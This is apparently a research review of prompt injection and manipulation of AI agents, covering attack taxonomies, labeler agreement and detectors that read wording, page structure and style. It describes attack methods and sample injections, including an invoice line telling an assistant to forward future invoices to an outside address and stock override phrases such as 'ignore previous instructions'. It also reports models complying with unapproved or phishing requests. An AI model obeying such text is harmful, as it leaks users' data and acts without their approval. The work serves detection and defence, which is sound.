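Boots's experiment has a control. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, agreed to help prepare a brief, and another agent later proposed an action that the user had not approved. The model requested that action in 26 of 60 cases without an appeal to its earlier agreement, and in 58 of 60 when the other agent added one. In a separate test, adding a claim of authority made no measurable difference, but the model was already making the unauthorized request every time, so the rate could not rise. Because this model was so easily misled, its results may not predict how stronger models behave.

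Wu and colleagues tested persuasion without any prompt injection on five web agent frameworks, all running the older GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and more than 80% with some strategies, such as posing as a trusted organization.

Newer models seem better at detecting obvious pressure. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, as email assistants. All six safely handled every phishing email from older public collections. In 180 tests with newly generated phishing emails, they failed to treat the email as unwanted 51 times and complied with the request 21 times. The models missed an email more often when it presented the request as a continuation of existing work (correlation 0.24), and less often when it used urgency (−0.20) or authority (−0.15).

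These correlations are weak and don't establish a cause, so Tan and colleagues also replaced the appeal to existing work with authority and urgency in emails to two models. Detection rose from 67% to 100% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 25% to 100% for GPT-5.4, though the batches were small. Urgent or official-sounding language is fairly easy to put on a list of suspicious phrases, but a request presented as the next step in shared work is harder to list because honest colleagues often write that way.

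## How taxonomies of manipulation are built

With enough labeled examples, a classifier may be able to learn to recognize a request presented as the next step in shared work, as a person can. The labels come from a taxonomy. To build one, researchers usually decide what it is for and exactly what they will label, choose the dimensions along which texts differ, and draft categories for each dimension. Several people then label the same texts, and the researchers measure how often the labelers agree and rewrite the categories that cause disagreement.

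### Purpose, unit and dimensions

A taxonomy's purpose determines which differences are worth recording. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy for matching defenses to attacks, with nine dimensions of two categories each. They included a dimension only if no other dimension made the same distinction, and if moving an attack from one category to the other changed what a defense had to do. Whether an injection tries to alter the agent's memory passes both tests. Some defenses limit what untrusted text can make an agent do, but those limits may not apply to a rule that an attacker has planted in memory, because the rule may look like trusted guidance when it comes back in a later session.

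The next decision is what to label. Chang and colleagues label the text together with the user's task and some facts about the system, such as which sources it trusts, because whether an instruction is hostile can depend on the task.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, use a smaller unit in their taxonomy, PIAtlas. They label the shortest stretch of text that does a particular job, so one email can carry several labels. Annotators need only the text to assign these labels, so a filter that receives only a tool output could learn them. But it couldn't tell whether an instruction is on the same topic as the user's task, which is one of the nine dimensions in the other scheme.

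Most schemes draw on four dimensions: the delivery route, the technique, the aim and the part of the agent affected. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize an invoice that contains a line claiming that, under the company's audit policy, the assistant must remember to send a copy of every future invoice to an outside address.

| Dimension | Question | Label for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
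| Delivery route | How did the text reach the agent? | Visible text in a document that the user supplied |
| Technique | How does the author try to get compliance? | A command backed by a claim of authority |
| Aim | What does the author want? | Copies of private documents |
| Part affected | Where in the agent does the text do its work? | Memory first, then actions |

One label can often change while the others stay the same. Moving the line into a hidden comment changes only the delivery route, and replacing the audit policy with a plea for urgent help changes only the technique. If a scheme mixes the dimensions in a single list, one attack can fit several categories for unrelated reasons. Mixing is common. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 existing taxonomies, standards and label sets and found that 709 of their 1,488 categories described something other than technique, such as the route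 or the aim.

### Drafting the categories

Categories can come from a theory of how manipulation works or from a collection of incidents. Damianakis and Psounis relied mainly on theory. They imagined an attacker who always makes the same request, such as a request to send meeting notes to an outside address, and asked what else in the text the attacker could change to make a model comply. They identified six things and made each one a class.

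| Class | What the author changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The command itself | Canceling earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Formatting text like a system message |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to a checker | Encoding the instruction |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming to be the reader's boss |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Describing a world with different rules |
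| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding the model to ask for confirmation |

These classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms.

Building a taxonomy from known incidents is simpler, but the taxonomy will miss types of manipulation that those incidents don't include. HackAPrompt, a 2023 list of 29 techniques, came from the research literature and a public competition, and according to Damianakis and Psounis it has no class for social engineering. Building from theory has the opposite weakness, since it can produce categories with hardly any known cases.

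The categories need rules for borderline texts. PIAtlas classifies a claim of authority as social engineering if it is made in ordinary prose, and as structural spoofing if it uses fake system formatting. A sender who claims a role is also using social engineering, but giving the model a persona is scenario framing. Arguing that the model should not refuse counts as social engineering too, while simply forbidding it to refuse is output coercion. Annotators apply the rules in a fixed order. They decode any disguised text first, because they can't apply the other rules until they can read it.

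Researchers can borrow categories of pressure from work on persuading people. Korgul and colleagues used Cialdini's seven principles in their tests on web agents. These partly match the seven techniques that PIAtlas lists under social engineering. The PIAtlas techniques are authority claims, emotional appeals, urgency and threats, pretexts, commitment, social proof, and argument or obligation. Authority, commitment and social proof are in both lists, and scarcity is close to urgency. Liking and unity, the two least effective principles in the web agent tests, have no separate technique in PIAtlas.

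Other label sets also cover persuasion. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues listed 40 techniques for persuading language models to break their safety rules. SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, has included tasks on finding persuasion techniques in news articles, and MentalManip is a collection of film dialogue labeled for manipulation between characters. The last two describe how people influence each other, so they could help detect pressure in an email, but they were not made for text that imitates a system message.

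### Measuring agreement

If two careful people assign different labels to the same text, a classifier has no clear target to learn. Counting how often they agree is not enough, because they would agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label the same 100 emails, and each labels 50 as manipulative and 50 as harmless. If they assigned the labels at random, they would agree on about half the emails (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

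The correction matters most for rare categories. If each person now marks only 5 of the 100 emails as manipulative, and their choices overlap on just one, they still agree on 92 emails. But chance alone would give 90.5% agreement (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is only about 0.16. Most kinds of manipulation are rare in ordinary inbound content, so a taxonomy can look reliable on raw agreement even if its labelers rarely mark the same texts.

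Language models now do much of the labeling. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 8,663 attack texts for PIAtlas and had to quote the words that justified each label. Damianakis then labeled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched with a micro-F1 score of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Micro-F1 combines precision and recall over all the labels, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

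These scores are high, but micro-F1 doesn't correct for chance. Instruction manipulation appears in 99% of the texts from benchmarks, and giving every one of those texts that single label would score about 0.68. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that only one person checked the labels, so nobody knows whether a second person would interpret the categories the same way.

Chang and colleagues compared labels from four OpenAI models with human labels on 1,049 attacks. One of the harder dimensions to label was whether an injection is on the same topic as the user's task, partly because people can define a topic broadly or narrowly. For example, a user's request for a hotel and an injected request for a flight both concern travel, but the team counted them as different topics. The team suggests that companies draw this line to suit their own applications.

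Disagreements like this one usually call for a sharper definition or a merged category. New categories need to pass a stricter test, or the list will grow with every new trick. Damianakis and Psounis would add a seventh class only if it works through a mechanism that the existing six don't cover, can't be expressed as a technique within one of them, appears in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and calls for a different kind of defense. They would merge two classes if models treated them as one.

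### Sorting by the part of the agent attacked

*AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts hostile content by the part of the agent it targets. Two further classes cover content aimed at groups of agents and at the humans who supervise them.

| Class | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display |
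| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Loaded or authoritative wording that slants a summary |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements planted in a knowledge base |
| Behavioral control | Action | Commands to send private data to an outsider |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A fake headline that makes trading agents sell together |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Technical summaries that a non-expert is likely to approve |

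Semantic manipulation is content that leads the agent to a conclusion the attacker wants. Of all the classes, it least resembles the phrases on a keyword list. Franklin and colleagues divide it into three kinds.

The first is biased phrasing and framing. A page might call a product "the industry-standard solution" and surround the phrase with similar praise. An agent that summarizes the page will tend to reproduce the slant, even though the page contains no instruction to do so. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which models' answers to logically equivalent math problems shifted with the comparative word in the question, such as "more" or "less", and models judged identical texts differently depending on the supposed author. In another experiment, shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. These results are decent evidence that framing affects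 models, but weaker evidence that someone writing a web page can use it to get a particular decision.

The second kind targets a model that checks another model's work, such as an LLM judge. The attacker presents a harmful request as something the checker would normally allow, such as a training exercise. This fits awkwardly under semantic manipulation, which Franklin and colleagues describe as working without overt commands, because the request is still a command and the framing only disguises it.

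Franklin and colleagues call the third kind persona hyperstition. People describe a model's personality online, those descriptions reach the model through web search or retraining, and it begins to act as described, which prompts more similar descriptions. They suggest that this may have happened to xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025. Descriptions written as jokes or sincere opinions would not count as manipulation, because the people who wrote them were not trying to steer an agent.

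The evidence for the six classes is uneven. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper, however, describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical. It also notes that many of its categories have no standard benchmark, so nobody can yet report a detector's recall on them.

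Sorting by target helps people who design agents, because each class identifies a part of the agent that needs protection, but the classes work less well as labels for a detector. The invoice belongs under both cognitive state and behavioral control, and Franklin and colleagues accept that such overlaps occur. A bigger problem is that the label can depend on facts outside the text. The fake headline is a systemic trap only if many similar agents read it and react in the same way, and its wording may be no different from that of a true headline. Franklin and colleagues also say that traps can be indistinguishable from harmless persuasive language.

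### Sorting by technique

CrowdStrike, a security company, maintains a long catalogue of prompt injection techniques. Its *What is prompt injection?* explains that each entry has a numbered code. Codes beginning with IM (injection method) record how the text reaches the model, and codes beginning with PT (prompting technique) record how the author words or packages it. PT0001, for example, is a plain, overt instruction. One attack often needs several codes, such as an IM code for a retrieved PDF and a PT code for a false claim of authority.

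The taxonomy has four broad classes above its numbered entries: overt, indirect, social or cognitive, and evasive. These mix dimensions, because "indirect" describes a route and the other three mostly describe techniques. The social or cognitive class covers only text in the user's own prompt, so the email that OpenAI published, which invented a permission and compliance system, would count as indirect. The class alone would not show that the email relied on a false claim of authority. The numbered codes avoid this problem by recording the route and the technique separately.

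CrowdStrike sells software that detects prompt injection, so it has a commercial reason to present the threat as large and growing. Its claim that the catalogue is the industry's largest is marketing, and the number of techniques depends heavily on how finely someone divides them. Still, a shared code for each technique helps a security team link an incident to a test and a fix.

Damianakis and Psounis compared how three widely used public schemes classify attacks. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, classifies prompt injection mainly by how it arrives, how it spreads and how the attacker encodes it. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, classifies attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage) and technique. NIST, the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the attacker's objective and capabilities. Of the three, only ATLAS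 has a category for structural spoofing.

### What categories add to a classifier

A classifier built on a taxonomy can give separate outputs for a text's aim and its disguise, while one without a taxonomy usually gives a single score for how hostile the text seems. For the email that OpenAI published, one output could indicate a claim of permission and another could indicate a request to send personal data outside the company. Neither is proof of an attack, but together they give whoever handles the flag something specific to check.

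Categories also show which kinds of attack a dataset lacks. *AttackEval* (2026) is deliberately balanced, with 25 handwritten prompts in each of ten categories, but most collections are uneven. Of the benchmark texts that Damianakis and Psounis labeled, 35% contained structural spoofing, 29% social engineering and 5% obfuscation. Four benchmarks often used to test agent defenses, including AgentDojo, covered only two to four of the six classes, and none included scenario framing. A detector trained and tested on such data could score well and still miss attacks from the missing classes.

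Even a collection that covers every category can miss combinations of them. Chang and colleagues checked nine benchmarks for all 144 possible pairs of categories from different dimensions and found that 19 never occurred. Most of the missing pairs were among the less common categories, where 15 of 36 pairs were absent.

To see whether such gaps matter, the team had a language model rewrite 40 attacks from AgentDojo. Each new version took effect only under a stated condition, stayed on the topic of the user's task, and changed the content of the agent's work without adding actions. None of the originals succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, but 7 of the rewritten versions did. When a small trained detector screened the model's inputs, 3 succeeded, but the model completed only 40% of the users' tasks. With an LLM judge that removed injected text, 3 also succeeded, and the model completed 90% of the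 tasks. Forty cases from one benchmark are too few to rank the defenses, but the original cases had shown no difference in how often attacks succeeded.

A taxonomy also lets researchers measure recall for each category. If a test set has 950 instruction overrides and 50 false claims, a detector that catches every override but no false claims has an overall recall of 95%. A buyer whose agent mostly needs protection from false claims couldn't tell from that figure that the detector misses them all. Real detectors can be this lopsided. Rai's missed nearly all the passages containing falsehoods.

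Knowing the category can also help a system choose a response. CrowdStrike recommends converting disguised text to a plain form before scanning it, and asking for further verification when a writer claims authority for a sensitive action. An attempt to plant a rule in the agent's memory calls for controls on what the agent can store. These responses are often less disruptive than deleting the text, since a system that has confirmed a claim of authority can leave the email alone.

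The taxonomies described here cannot detect manipulation on their own, because they are designed to sort attacks and have no category for harmless text. PIAtlas counts an undisguised command as instruction manipulation. By that test, a line in a legitimate README telling the reader to run an installer would count too. To tell attacks from harmless text, a classifier needs examples of both, and often some knowledge of the user's task.

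### Whether a closed list goes out of date

Attackers keep inventing techniques, so a fixed list of categories may fall behind. CrowdStrike's catalogue shows how quickly a detailed list can grow. Pangea's *The Prompt Injection Taxonomy*, a poster from a company that CrowdStrike has since acquired, had more than 150 methods. In July 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) added 18 techniques, bringing its total to more than 200, and CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* now gives the total as more than 220. A classifier with one output per technique would need new training data every few months. Until it was retrained, it would put new techniques in the wrong category or pass them as harmless.

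One response is to group categories into broader classes. The 1,488 categories that Damianakis and Psounis collected all fit into six classes. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the people who sorted the categories had also designed the classes. A class as broad as instruction manipulation can also include almost any new command without helping a detector recognize it.

Attackers' aims change less than their techniques. They can word a request in many ways, but most still want data, money, publicity or disruption. *PromptSleuth* (2025) makes a similar argument. It groups injection techniques into three categories (forging the system prompt, disguising text as the user's request, and manipulating the model's behavior) and says all three aim to control what the model does. A detector that looks for this goal needs less updating when the wording changes.

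Attackers' aims still change, mostly when agents gain new abilities. Nobody could plant a lasting rule in an agent's memory before agents had memories. Franklin and colleagues describe a trap in which a page gets an agent to create further agents under the attacker's control, which works only on systems that can create agents. A list of aims probably needs a review whenever developers give an agent a new tool or kind of storage, but these changes are at least easier to notice than new wording.

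Researchers can test the objection by leaving one category out of the training data and checking whether the detector still catches it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports such a test of a detector called AdvGuard, which was trained on three of four attack families at a time and tested on the fourth. On average it caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false alarms. All four families were meant to make a model reveal its operator's instructions, so the result supports the idea that a detector can recognize a familiar aim even when the technique is new. But the harmless prompts in the test came from the same collection as those used in training, which may have made the task easier.

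Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that classifiers trained to detect attacks had partly learned to recognize each dataset's style. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets the classifier had never seen. Fomin also compared leaving a single dataset out of training with leaving out a whole category of attack.

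| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injection | 62.3% | 61.6% |

Harmful requests, in which a user openly asks for forbidden content, differ from the other categories in their aim, and leaving them out hurt detection the most. This fits the claim that a new aim is harder to detect than a new technique, though the evidence comes from only one category.

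Indirect injection is the category that matters most for inbound content, yet removing every example of it from the training data lowered the classifier's performance on it by less than a percentage point. The classifier did poorly with or without those examples, so the small drop probably means that examples from other datasets had taught it very little about a new dataset, rather than that it can recognize a category it wasn't trained on. If so, adding a category to the taxonomy and collecting examples from a few sources may protect an agent hardly better than leaving the category out.

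## What wording and structure reveal

People can label texts with a taxonomy, but a classifier needs features, which are measurable properties of a text, such as whether a word appears in it or how much of it is in capital letters. A filter can compute features of wording and structure from the text and its formatting, without information about the user or the task.

### Counting words

The simplest approach gives each word its own feature. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses up to 20,000 words and two-word phrases, weighted by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A term's weight rises with the number of times it appears in the text and falls with the number of other texts that contain it. The paper also uses yes-or-no features for overriding instructions, mentioning the system prompt, disregarding rules and giving the model a new role. Each of these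 works much like a keyword rule, but a match doesn't decide the verdict alone, because the classifier also weighs the rest of the text.

Word counts can miss attacks that are short or heavily formatted, so *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) adds eight features of a text's form, including unusual length, dense punctuation, a high share of capital letters and repeated characters. The team chose these features by inspecting attacks.

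Some injections are openly addressed to machines. Of the 7,887 that Khodayari and colleagues found in HTTP headers, 6,535 were in a header named X-AI and 1,022 in one named X-LLM. Such openness is easy to detect, but a page can also have good reasons to address machines. Claims of authority and urgency are harder to measure from wording. A classifier can learn weights for "urgent" and "policy", but both words are so common in honest office email that they are weak evidence on their own.

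### Mirror: a classifier trained on matched texts

A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, can detect manipulation well from wording if its training data is good. In attack datasets, however, hostile and harmless examples often differ in language, length, topic or format, and a classifier will learn those differences if they are the easiest way to separate the two groups. In March 2026, *The Mirror Design Pattern* described a way to arrange training data, called Mirror, that addresses this problem. Classifiers trained on less structured data had partly learned to look for words such as "secret" and "password", which also appear in plenty of harmless text.

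Mirror divides the training data into 32 cells, one for each of eight attack categories in each of four languages. Every cell pairs hostile texts with harmless ones of similar format, topic and length. The categories are instruction override, role-play jailbreak, probing for the model's hidden setup, data theft, adversarial suffix (a string added to a request to make a model comply), indirect injection, obfuscation and constraint bypass.

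| Language | Hostile texts in a typical cell | Harmless texts in a cell |
|---|---|---|
| English | 234 | 199 |
| Russian | 31 | 27 |
| Chinese | 25 | 21 |
| Arabic | 22 | 19 |

Public data filled all of the cells but one, 31 in total. The exception, constraint bypass in Russian, had only two marginal candidates. The finished training set had 5,000 texts, and about three-quarters of those in the cells were in English.

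The classifier's features are sequences of three to five characters. The word "ignore" contains nine of them, not counting those that include surrounding spaces, from "ign" to "gnore". "Ignoring" contains six of those nine, so the classifier can recognize a variant it has never seen. In earlier experiments, whole words worked well for role-play and instruction overrides but missed suffixes, obfuscation and indirect injection. Character sequences handled these better. Encoded text, for example, has recognizable runs of characters even though it contains no ordinary words.

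The classifier keeps at most 15,000 sequences and records only whether each one is present. Its score is

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is 1 if that sequence appears in the text and 0 if it doesn't, each w is a learned weight, and b is a constant. The classifier flags a text if its score is above zero.

The test used 524 texts that were not in the training data, 248 hostile and 276 harmless. It compared the classifier with the smallest version of Prompt Guard 2, which has 22 million parameters.

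| | Mirror classifier | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile texts caught, of 248 | 238 | 110 |
| Harmless texts flagged, of 276 | 31 | 14 |
| Recall | 96.0% | 44.4% |
| Precision | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| False positive rate | 11.2% | 5.1% |
| Mean time per text | 0.32 ms | 109 ms |

The Mirror classifier has more than twice the false positive rate of the other detector. Its precision is nearly the same only because it also catches more than twice as many attacks and almost half the test texts are hostile.

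The comparison also favors the Mirror classifier in some ways, since it was trained on the same eight categories and four languages used in the test, while Prompt Guard 2 ran unmodified at its default threshold. A lower threshold might have caught more attacks at the same 11.2% false positive rate, but the paper doesn't include that result. Still, the gap in recall is very large, and the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 had almost the same recall as the smaller one.

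None of the eight categories covers false claims, urgency or appeals to authority. The classifier's 96% recall on this test is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the email that OpenAI published, which relied on an invented permission.

An earlier experiment measured how much matching contributes by mixing matched and unmatched training data in five proportions and comparing F1 scores. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are.) F1 was 0.788 with no matched data and 0.837 with only matched data, a real but modest gain. The project also found that 18.6% of the test set had leaked into the unmatched training data, which would have made the unmatched classifier look much better than it was.

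*The Mirror Design Pattern* also reports 14.1% recall and 99.2% precision for its filter of 75 keyword patterns, supposedly on the same test. The recall is possible, since it corresponds to 35 of the 248 hostile texts. The precision is not, because 35 correct flags would give 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one. A precision of 99.2% requires about 124 correct flags for each false one, which at 14.1% recall means nearly 900 hostile texts. The keyword figures seem to come from another, larger test set, so they are not strictly comparable with those for the other two detectors.

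### Why a quoted attack looks like an attack

The Mirror classifier did much worse on 2,386 harmless documents about security, such as white papers and write-ups of hacking exercises, which quote or discuss attacks. It flagged 51.9% of them, or about 1,240 documents. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. (The paper gives the same size, 2,386, for a mixed test set from an earlier stage of the project, so one of the two numbers may be a slip.)

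The scoring formula explains most of this. A report that quotes an attack contains nearly every character sequence in the attack, so the same weights go into its score. Whether the author is using the words or mentioning them depends on how the surrounding sentence relates to the quotation. The classifier can't represent that relationship because it adds up the weights without regard to where the sequences appear. It can learn that "explain" is weak evidence that a text is harmless, but not that "explain why this phrase is risky" changes the role of the phrase.

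*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found the same problem in a linear classifier that uses words. The classifier gave a 0.717 probability of injection to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in a legal research tool. It gave 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking, although the request didn't quote an attack. The words with high weights included "system", "tool", "internal", "instructions", "disregard" and "hidden", most of which are ordinary vocabulary for anyone who works on AI agents. Two neural classifiers in the same study also flagged too much harmless text, but nobody can read the reason from their weights in this way.

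Raising the Mirror classifier's threshold from 0 to 2 cut false alarms on the security documents to 12.3%, but the paper doesn't report how many attacks the classifier would still catch. Prompt Guard 2 takes word order into account, which may be why it flagged fewer of the documents, but its false alarm rate of 21.3% is still far too high for an agent that reads technical material.

### Recognizing a paraphrase

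The detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* analyzes wording with the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to compare proteins. The algorithm finds the stretches of two sequences that match best, allowing for substitutions and gaps. The detector applies it to words instead of amino acids, comparing each text with 187 known attack phrases. An exact match between two words adds 3 to the score, a listed synonym adds 2, and an unrelated word or a gap subtracts 1.

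If a text replaces all three words in "ignore previous instructions" with listed synonyms, the alignment scores 6, compared with 9 for an exact copy. The ratio is 0.67, which is above the detector's threshold of 0.6. A keyword filter would need a separate pattern for each combination of synonyms.

To see what this adds, the study first ran 26 existing keyword detectors on six datasets, then added the alignment detector.

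| Dataset | Attacks caught by keywords alone | Attacks caught with alignment added | Harmless texts flagged by keywords alone | Harmless texts flagged with alignment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| NotInject | none in set | none in set | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | none in set | none in set |
| AgentHarm | 44 of 176 | 44 of 176 | 56 of 176 | 56 of 176 |
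| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| Artificial documents | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Most of the benefit on public data came from deepset, a collection with many paraphrased attacks, and even there the combined system missed 46 of the 60 attacks. On NotInject, a set of harmless texts with vocabulary typical of attacks, false alarms rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. For example, a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration combines a verb for revealing with a noun for instructions. Synonyms make the detector more sensitive to any text about instructions, hostile or not. AgentHarm is a poor test of either method because it contains harmful requests, not injections.

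The keyword detectors alone caught between 1.7% and 97.8% of attacks, depending on the dataset. A separate test on 8,276 attack texts from three other benchmarks explains some of the variation. On average, the detectors caught about 99% of attempts to steal data and 92% of explicit overrides, but only about 37% of injections that read like ordinary task requests.

### Comparing the source with the visible page

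Structure can provide evidence that wording doesn't. If a page's source contains a sentence that human visitors can't see, someone may have written it for machines. Khodayari and colleagues checked whether visitors could see the injections they found. About 70% were in places that browsers never display and needed no further check. For the rest, the team loaded each page in an automated browser, waited 30 seconds, found the element containing the text, and tested whether it was visible. The tests checked properties such as the element's size, position, and contrast with the background, and whether anything covered it. Of the 2,939 injections they could still find in page elements, 2,703 (92%) were hidden.

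This method needs a separate test for each way of hiding text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) compares the source with the visible page, so it doesn't matter how the text was hidden. The tool first uses a model to look for passages close in meaning to any of ten suspicious phrases. It then renders an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear and reads the text in the image with optical character recognition (OCR). If suspicious words in the source are missing from the OCR result, the tool reports them as hidden.

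Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, and got three false alarms, all caused by OCR errors. The tool also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one, most of which were CVs and academic papers. But Murray had found many of these documents by searching Google for stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on the tool's list, so this result is weak evidence that the tool can detect hidden text with unfamiliar wording. The tool took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper, so it suits a one-time check of submitted documents better than an agent waiting for a page to load.

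Websites sometimes hide text for legitimate reasons, such as form fields that hold security tokens and descriptions for people who use screen readers. Comparing the source with the visible page is therefore most useful alongside a check on wording, which is how PhantomLint uses it. The comparison also can't detect an attack written in visible text, like the email that OpenAI published.

A detector can use this evidence only if it receives the page's source, and some systems convert pages to plain text before anything reads them. When Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarize pages, the models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% with HTML. The markup may have helped the models recognize that the injected text was hidden. But part of the difference comes from the roughly 20% of HTML runs that produced no usable answer, mostly because the page was too long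 for the model.

### Characters, position and breaks in style

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected 38,675 web pages containing injections. They took 32,187 of the injections from pages that a browser agent run by the AI company Perplexity had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy. Only 17 of the 38,675 injections were classified as disguising text with an encoding, but 24.4% shared no language with their page, usually because the injection was in English and the page wasn't. Software can detect a change of language with little computation, but ordinary multilingual pages and quotations also contain such changes.

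Where a text appears can also help reveal manipulation, since a command is more unusual in an image description than in a help page. In this collection, 29% of injections were in ordinary paragraphs, 26% in user-posted content, 22% in shared documents and 9% in emails or messages. Only about 8% were in places such as comments, attributes and hidden fields.

That is very different from the Common Crawl study, where 87% of injections were invisible. The two studies covered different material, since a public web archive doesn't contain private email or shared documents. Chen and colleagues also required every injection to be detectable in a screenshot of the page and moved any that weren't, so their figures probably understate how often people hide injected text.

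Position also raises a practical problem, because a page can be much longer than the text a small detector can process at once. Their own detector splits a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, scores each one, and uses the highest score for the whole page. An injection in the last paragraph then counts as much as one in the first. But a longer page has more windows, and each is another chance for a false alarm.

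An injection often has a different author from the text around it, so it may differ in style. The second new detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* uses methods from forensic linguistics to detect such differences. It divides a document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens and measures nine features in each, including average word and sentence length, punctuation, variety of vocabulary, and the shares of imperative verbs and capital letters. It then measures how much each window's profile differs from the next one's, and flags the document if the largest difference is above a threshold. It ignores texts under 100 tokens because the measurements are too unstable.

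On the study's artificial documents, adding this detector to the keyword rules raised the number of attacks caught from 24 to all 30, with no false alarms. However, the author had designed those documents knowing what the detector measures, and many of the injections were in capitals or made blatant demands. On the 50 business documents with paraphrased injections, the style detector alone caught none of the 30 attacks, so its F1 dropped from 1.000 to 0.000. These injections matched the conversational style of the rest of each document, so there was no break in style to detect. The detector also made no difference on the five public datasets, where most texts were too short for it.

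### How style and placement affect detection

In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) tested wording and placement separately, which makes it easier to see what detectors rely on. Their benchmark, also from Perplexity, has 14,719 artificial web pages, some with injections in one of three styles. Explicit injections are direct commands with familiar trigger phrases. Indirect injections use professional language, such as a reference to standard procedure. Stealth injections avoid the usual attack vocabulary and present the request as routine information, such as a customer service update.

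The team ran more than 20 models and model settings on the benchmark and averaged their balanced accuracy, which is the mean of recall and the share of harmless pages that a detector correctly passes.

| Style of injection | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 84.9% |
| Indirect | 77.1% |
| Stealth | 74.6% |

Balanced accuracy drops by 10.3 points from explicit to stealth injections. Harmless pages have no injection style, so if the team used the same harmless pages for each row, the whole difference comes from recall. Recall makes up half of balanced accuracy, so it would have fallen by about 21 points.

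Detectors were also better at finding injections in hidden places, such as comments and form fields, than at finding ones that a language model had worked into the visible text. They scored lowest on injections in footers and table cells, but there were only a few samples of each.

These results suggest that detectors treat hidden markup as suspicious. In another test that supports this, the team added harmless elements that resemble places where injections hide, such as ordinary comments and hidden fields. Average balanced accuracy fell from 90.2% on pages with none of these elements to 81.2% on pages with three, and adding more made little further difference. When the team trained their own detector without examples of these elements, it memorized common attack vocabulary and did poorly on realistic attacks.

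They also trained versions of that detector without some kinds of page, then tested each version on the kinds left out of its training. The typical F1 score was 0.905.

| Left out of training | F1 on the pages left out |
|---|---|
| Some websites | 0.935 |
| Some attack types | 0.863 |
| Some placements | 0.788 |

Detection suffered more when attacks appeared in a new part of the page than when they were of a new type. Training data collected using a taxonomy may therefore be inadequate even if it covers every technique, if all the examples are in the same few parts of a page.

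Chen and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts of this kind with the same basic idea as Mirror, but with a closer match. Each page with an injection has a twin that is identical except that the injection is missing. They trained a detector with 0.8 billion parameters on these pairs, penalizing it for wrong verdicts and also for scoring the two pages too close together. The second penalty is roughly

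max(0, m − s₁ + s₂)

where s₁ is the score of the page with the injection, s₂ is the score of its twin, and m is the gap the team wanted. Topic and layout are the same on both pages, so they can't help the detector tell the pages apart.

The test set had equal numbers of hostile and harmless pages, so readers can calculate recall from the published accuracy and false positive rates.

| Detector | Format | Recall | False positive rate |
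|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs | HTML | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| Trained on pairs | Markdown | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Markdown | 96.7% | 15.1% |

Markdown is a text format that keeps headings and links but drops most of the markup. The trained detector did much better with HTML than with Markdown, although the injection was present in both. At a stricter threshold that kept false alarms just under 1%, its recall works out at about 97% on HTML and 84% on Markdown. GPT-6 Astra, which the team only prompted to look for injections, did equally well with both.

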